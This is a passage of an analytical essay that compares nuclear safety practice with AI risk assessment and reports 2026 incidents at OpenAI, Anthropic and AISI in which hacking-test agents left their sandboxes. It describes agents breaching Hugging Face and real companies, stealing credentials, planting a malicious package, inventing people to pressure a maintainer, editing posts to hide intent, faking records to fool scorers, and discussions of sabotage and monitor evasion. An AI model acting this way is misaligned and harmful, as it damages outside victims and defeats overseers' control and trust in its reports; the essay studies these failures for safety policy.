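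Several of these texts specify an amount of harm, but none sets a maximum probability for it. Under Marburger's definition of risk, if society accepted an average of 0.001 casualties a year from a model, an accident with 50 casualties would need a probability below 1 in 50,000 a year, and one with 2,000 casualties a probability below 1 in 2 million. Nobody could currently show that a model meets either limit, which is a good reason to leave them out of a law. But without such limits, "acceptable" means whatever the developer can defend if a regulator asks.

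California's words "single incident" are also hard to apply to AI. If one faulty model gave the same wrong dose in 60 hospitals and killed one patient in each, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 60. The model would also have to be acting in one of the listed ways, and giving a wrong dose by mistake is probably not one of them.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a threshold. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company's chief scientist acknowledges that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal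 leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

### What a "low" rating means

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A misaligned model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. The rating covers the risk that such a model, working inside an organisation, tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely.

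Anthropic looked at eight ways this could happen. A model might do safety research badly on purpose, hide a back door in computer code, corrupt the data used to train its successors or copy itself to outside computers. For each kind of misalignment, the company in effect estimated

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if nothing stops it × chance that nothing stops it

Anthropic rated the first factor high for the misalignment it already knew about, because its models had misbehaved, but it rated the harm low, since the models mostly seemed to be trying too hard to finish a task. For severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, the argument depends mainly on the first factor. Anthropic says its tests and monitoring would probably have revealed such misalignment.

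That claim depends in turn on another, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that a model was severely misaligned. Let p be that chance and d the chance that monitoring would have exposed the problem. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance that the model is misaligned anyway is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If d is 95%, the chance drops from 10% to about 0.6%. If the model is good at hiding and d is only 30%, the chance drops only to about 7%. Several of the report's arguments rely on the same assumption about hiding, so they could all fail together if that assumption is wrong.

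Anthropic gives no number for its "low" rating, so readers cannot tell whether it means one in 100 or one in 100,000. For dangers outside the eight paths, the company relies largely on having searched carefully and found no other paths. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the records of one security incident involving a model the report covers.

The report describes the situation on 15 July, according to thezvi's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Nine days later, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with an earlier model, Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated "very low". Comparison is a sensible shortcut, but small differences add up. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the last and still counts as similar, the tenth carries 2.6 times the original risk.

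Anthropic had also raised an earlier risk rating, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, after it found that the first rating had relied on automatic filters with a gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Even so, a report that breaks its argument into separate claims is much more useful than a bare assurance, because an outsider can challenge each claim. The company's decision to raise its own rating also gives some reason to think that the exercise is not just for show.

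### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear engineers have about 20,000 reactor-years of experience, but the frequency of core melts is still uncertain. AI developers have much less experience. If one kind of model has run for a year without a catastrophe, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that catastrophes happen less than about three times a year on average.

The record also goes out of date quickly. A reactor may run for 40 years with much the same core, whereas a developer can replace its best model within months. The new model's safety may depend on abilities the old one lacked.

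Rare mistakes also become frequent when many copies of a model are running. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10 million tasks and its copies do 100 million tasks a day, they will make about ten such mistakes daily. Copies share weaknesses too, which makes them less reliable at checking each other's work. Suppose a checker misses 1% of harmful actions by chance, but in 10% of cases the flaw that caused the action also prevents the checker from detecting it. The checker then misses almost 11% of harmful actions. A second checker built from the same model would hardly help, because it would miss the same 10%.

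People who want to misuse a model look for weak points, as terrorists would at a fuel store, so analysts cannot use past accidents to estimate how likely they are to succeed. Unlike a reactor, a model might also try to get around its safeguards, and it might recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own standard, partly because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

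These differences are mostly reasons not to copy the nuclear industry's frequencies, but some of them make AI easier to manage. A developer can run the same dangerous situation thousands of times in a simulation, which nobody can do with a core melt. It sees small failures every day and can study them as precursors of larger ones. It can also withdraw or correct a faulty model everywhere at once, as long as it still controls all the copies. It loses that control if someone steals the model or if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

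The deterministic half of nuclear safety transfers better to AI than the probabilistic half. Engineers assume that a pipe has broken, and a developer can likewise assume that a model is hostile and check whether the next barrier would stop it. OpenAI now does a version of this by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments. Such a test can reveal a cliff edge even while experts disagree about how likely a hostile model is, but it only shows what those models could do when they were tested.

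### The case for general resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that policy should start from such scenarios. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. In earlier work they argued that estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to count and no theory to calculate from.

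They still recommend that governments build resilience, which means measures that help whatever goes wrong, such as better computer security, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and research to reduce the uncertainty. They oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few companies, because such policies concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those companies fails.

The nuclear record supports much of this. A portable generator on high ground helps against a flood, a fire or an accident that nobody has imagined. At Fukushima, an argument over which earthquake model was right delayed protection that would have been useful under several models. OpenAI responded to the July incident largely with ordinary security work, such as isolating programs from the internet and removing shared services that an intruder could exploit.

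But even general measures have to be planned around a scenario. American operators bought their portable equipment to cope with the loss of all alternating current, and they used that assumption to decide how many generators and hoses to buy and how quickly they had to connect them. Without a scenario, a developer could not decide how many people should watch its models at night, or whether an alarm must work even if a model tries to switch it off.

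Resilience also relies on recovering afterwards, so it helps less against irreversible harm. And a risk that is called speculative can later become real. The escape of AI agents from a test was hypothetical in 2023, and it happened in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that such an escape is far from the catastrophe others predict, and that people contained this one with familiar methods.

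### Any imagined harm

A regulator also needs some way to dismiss a warning. Otherwise, anyone could block a project by imagining a bad enough outcome, as the German judges pointed out in the CERN case. Stopping a project also does harm, such as delaying the discovery of medicines or leaving security flaws unfixed. Planners therefore need some kind of cutoff.

The choice of cutoff still matters. The German court's conditions and OpenAI's criteria both require a causal path to the harm, but OpenAI's also require a good test of the capability. A warning could therefore meet the court's conditions but not OpenAI's criteria because nobody has built the test yet. For such a risk, it would be more sensible to pay for the test and take cheap precautions in the meantime.

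The cutoff can also depend on what the precaution costs. Suppose wider monitoring costs a developer $1 billion a year and a severe accident would do $200 billion of damage, the low end of OpenAI's definition. The monitoring pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an accident by half a percentage point. A partial version that costs $10 million a year only has to lower it by 0.005 percentage points. A developer or government would need a much stronger warning to justify halting all development for a year, which could cost far more than the monitoring.

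Both calculations depend on guessed probabilities, and a developer who dislikes the result can change the guesses. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed safety arguments applies here too, since a very low estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. An outside reviewer who does not profit from the release could make the company defend its guesses, though the reviewer could not supply the true probabilities either.

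## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so it can work through a task in many steps. Developers give agents hacking exercises to learn how much damage an agent could do as a hacker. These exercises usually run inside a "sandbox", a virtual computer closed off from other systems. In 2026, agents in such exercises attacked real organisations. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in early August.

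Most of the evidence about what these three had expected comes from accounts they wrote afterwards, when they had an interest in looking careful. Some evidence also comes from a few earlier texts, including the agents' instructions.

### A sandbox with a shared service

OpenAI measures hacking skill with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. For these tests, OpenAI switches off the filters that block hacking requests in its public products, so that it can measure the most a model can do. Without those filters, the safety of people outside the test depends more on the sandbox.

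According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company designed the sandbox's network controls to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, visits to forbidden destinations and traffic that staff could not trace. OpenAI had therefore considered that an agent might reach the internet, and relied on these controls to stop it. It had "tested and validated" the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But agents needed to install software, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal package service that could reach the internet.

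OpenAI had apparently not considered that agents from separate tests might work together. Its list of risks does not mention this, and it later called the agents' coordination "unexpected". Neither account includes an earlier estimate of how likely an escape was, or evidence that anybody had dismissed the possibility as too unlikely. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, and the model that led the attack was a research model that the company never meant to release.

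METR, an outside organisation that tests AI agents, had published a related warning in May 2026, in a report on how agents had behaved earlier that year. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents had cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. This gave good reason to expect cheating in a long, hard test, but little reason to expect that hundreds of agents would organise it together.

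### What OpenAI's staff saw in May and June

On 8 May, during training, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the service. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

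On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the service, and a security monitor raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and recognised the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic took the service down on 4 July. This time staff found the unauthorised administrator access. They rebuilt the service, closed the known gaps and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again within a day.

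Stopping the run on 27 June would have delayed one of OpenAI's evaluations. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have been more expensive, adding roughly 20% to the computing bill by OpenAI's later estimate.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had described it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that it existed or why it mattered. TEPCO's tsunami engineers had also known of a danger that the people in charge of the reactors did not act on, but there a senior manager had heard the warning in person.

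OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board was running. Rebuilding the service deleted the agents' messages but did not remove what the model had learned.

### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI meant to keep tens of thousands of agents apart. On 8 July, one of them started a new message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

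The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the group could learn from the results.

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share models and data. On 10 July an agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Agents broke into the company's systems the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran code on dozens of servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code.

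Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It cut the attackers off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. By then it had gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI found the connection because agents were also attacking OpenAI. On 19 July, its security monitor flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. Less than three hours later, agents there read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitor. Investigators linked the two attacks the next day.

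### Impossible tasks and an imaginary examiner

Most of the agents that turned to the message board were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and METR cites an ExploitGym estimate of 30% to 40%. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 22%, possibly because its scorer accepted a flag however an agent obtained it, so some impossible tasks may have counted as solved.

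The agents gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face. They quickly worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had read the published description of the test and expected an examiner to check whether they had used the specified weakness. They spent days looking for a way to deceive that examiner, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions as a motive, but confirms that its version of the test did not include the check the agents expected.

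OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. None of the three was rare by July. About a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

Such behaviour can be rare in a single agent and still likely in a large experiment. If each of 30,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. After that the agents are no longer independent, because the others only have to come across the message. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

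METR discusses the limits of its investigation at length. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically and could have misled the investigators without their noticing.

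The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of why the safeguards failed and how training had produced the behaviour. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the Kemeny Commission examined the operators, the supplier and the regulator. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of root causes after such incidents, and that these investigations could take weeks or months.

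### A closed door that was open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

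Of the documents written before any of these events, the instructions show most clearly that Anthropic took isolation for granted, much as Japan's old guideline on blackouts was based on the assumption that the power would come back. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had confirmed the isolation by checking every connection before the tests began, a step that Anthropic now lists among those that could have prevented the incidents. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machine would have taken almost no effort.

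Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real web address. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of data. It recognised in its written reasoning that the systems were real, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further in.
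- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Mythos 5 had considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, and wrote that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay". It rejected that possibility, partly because it thought the date on the machines, 2026, had to be staged. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

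Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. This explanation is persuasive for how the incidents began, since a model told to attack a simulated network had no obvious reason to hold back. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out that its target was real. Anthropic itself thinks Mythos 5 went too far by publishing the package, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

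Six affected runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which sounds reassuring. But the rate combines two others:

chance of an incident = chance that the machine is online × chance that the model attacks if it is

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a working connection. If only 1% did, a model attacked a real target in about one of every 235 of those runs. So the low overall figure may mostly reflect how often the isolation worked.

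### An accepted risk that changed

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. It wanted to see what a capable human attacker could do with the same model, and the agents needed to download tools. Its sandbox did not fail, and no agent tried to break out of it.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that the risk of internet access had been "judged to be acceptable" for earlier models and that the institute "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Of the three organisations, only AISI describes weighing this risk and accepting it. It had not anticipated that an agent would use the connection against real people, and it had not instructed agents to avoid this, because there had been no clear need for such instructions before.

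Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

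Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere because the runs were not independent. One agent had left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to one agent's sustained effort.

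The timing gives some reason to doubt that the field learned quickly. OpenAI had disclosed its incident four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave. Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests two days before, after finding signs of trouble in its models' records, though it did not publish its findings until 30 July.

### Pauses and a new burden of proof

OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July and removed the package service from its sandboxes. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company reported "significant cost and delays" to its research.

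Anthropic also temporarily halted some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

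OpenAI's most useful change may be its new rule for responding to alarms. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action by a model. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They would therefore need a reason to let a test continue, whereas the responders on 27 June needed a reason to stop it. The new rule is closer to how the Kalkar standard treats doubt about a reactor.

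The rule, like a portable generator at a flooded plant, works only if people act in time. In July, about three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak of Hugging Face's data, so an hour's delay would have left plenty of time. AISI shut its tests down within an hour of its alarm, but the alarm came so late that the behaviour had by then been going on for up to three days.

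OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so testing them on the same incident favors them. Also, the June alert had reached the right people, but they let the test run.

OpenAI has since introduced safety cases. One for a test like ExploitGym would have to support at least three claims: that agents cannot leave the sandbox, that somebody will notice if they do, and that this person will stop them in time. Before July, OpenAI had evidence for the first claim because it had tested the sandbox. Its support for the second was weak because the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not cover these tests, and the decision of 27 June contradicted the third.

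Writing all this down could have exposed the other two weaknesses while they were still easy to fix, though it would not have revealed the unknown flaws in the package service. A safety case also needs a rule for when to reopen it. AISI's judgement about internet access may have been sound at the time, but it went out of date as the models improved.

### The case that these were testing errors

On the mildest reading, test organisers made mistakes that did little harm, and everybody learned from them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His colleague Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't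 trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

The conditions were also unusual, because all three organisations had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of these models. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some set-ups. As a crude estimate, the same reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and a single agent found the logins that made it possible. Developers will also have to keep testing models without safeguards if they want to know what someone who stole the models could do with them.

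Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left the board, and others argued over tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. This suggests that training in ethical behaviour had some effect, but not enough to stop the group.

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two cases in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". AISI's case was the third. The discoveries were not all independent, because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, and people will find more incidents once they start looking for them.

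### The case that they were precursors

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". On this reading, the attack was a precursor, like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

The comparison fits the events inside OpenAI even better. Agents had already taken over the package service once, in late June. Staff treated this mainly as a software flaw, repaired it, and restarted the tests two days later. American regulators had similarly filed the Davis-Besse incident under "valve malfunction". In both cases, people recorded the faulty part but did not correct the behaviour that made it dangerous. The sequence took eighteen months to recur at Three Mile Island and about a day at OpenAI.

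The agents also sometimes falsified their own records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained commands or results that an agent had faked. The fakes were small and obvious, and in the cases METR saw, they were meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But developers rely on the same records to notice when a sandbox has failed. If agents learned to alter them well, one skill would defeat two layers of protection, just as the flood at Fukushima disabled both the main cooling pumps and the backup power.

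The comparison is weakest when it is used to predict a worse accident. Engineers could work out what would happen if the Davis-Besse sequence took place at full power, because they could calculate how fast the core would lose water, but nobody can calculate what would follow if more capable agents behaved as the agents did in July. METR found agents that were trying to get a passing score, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents are strong evidence that developers cannot take isolation for granted, but much weaker evidence about how bad the next failure would be.

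If impossible tasks and wrong instructions caused most of the trouble, better tests will remove most of it. The 93% figure from OpenAI's message board supports this explanation. But if training rewards models for getting around obstacles, the same behaviour will appear in ordinary work. OpenAI's review supports that explanation too, because attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during one training run used to produce the research model, and some of them earned rewards. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the conduct of AISI's agents "genie behavior", a name that suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted.

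AISI's runs are a small test of the two explanations. In some, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. In others, the agent targeted real people even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.
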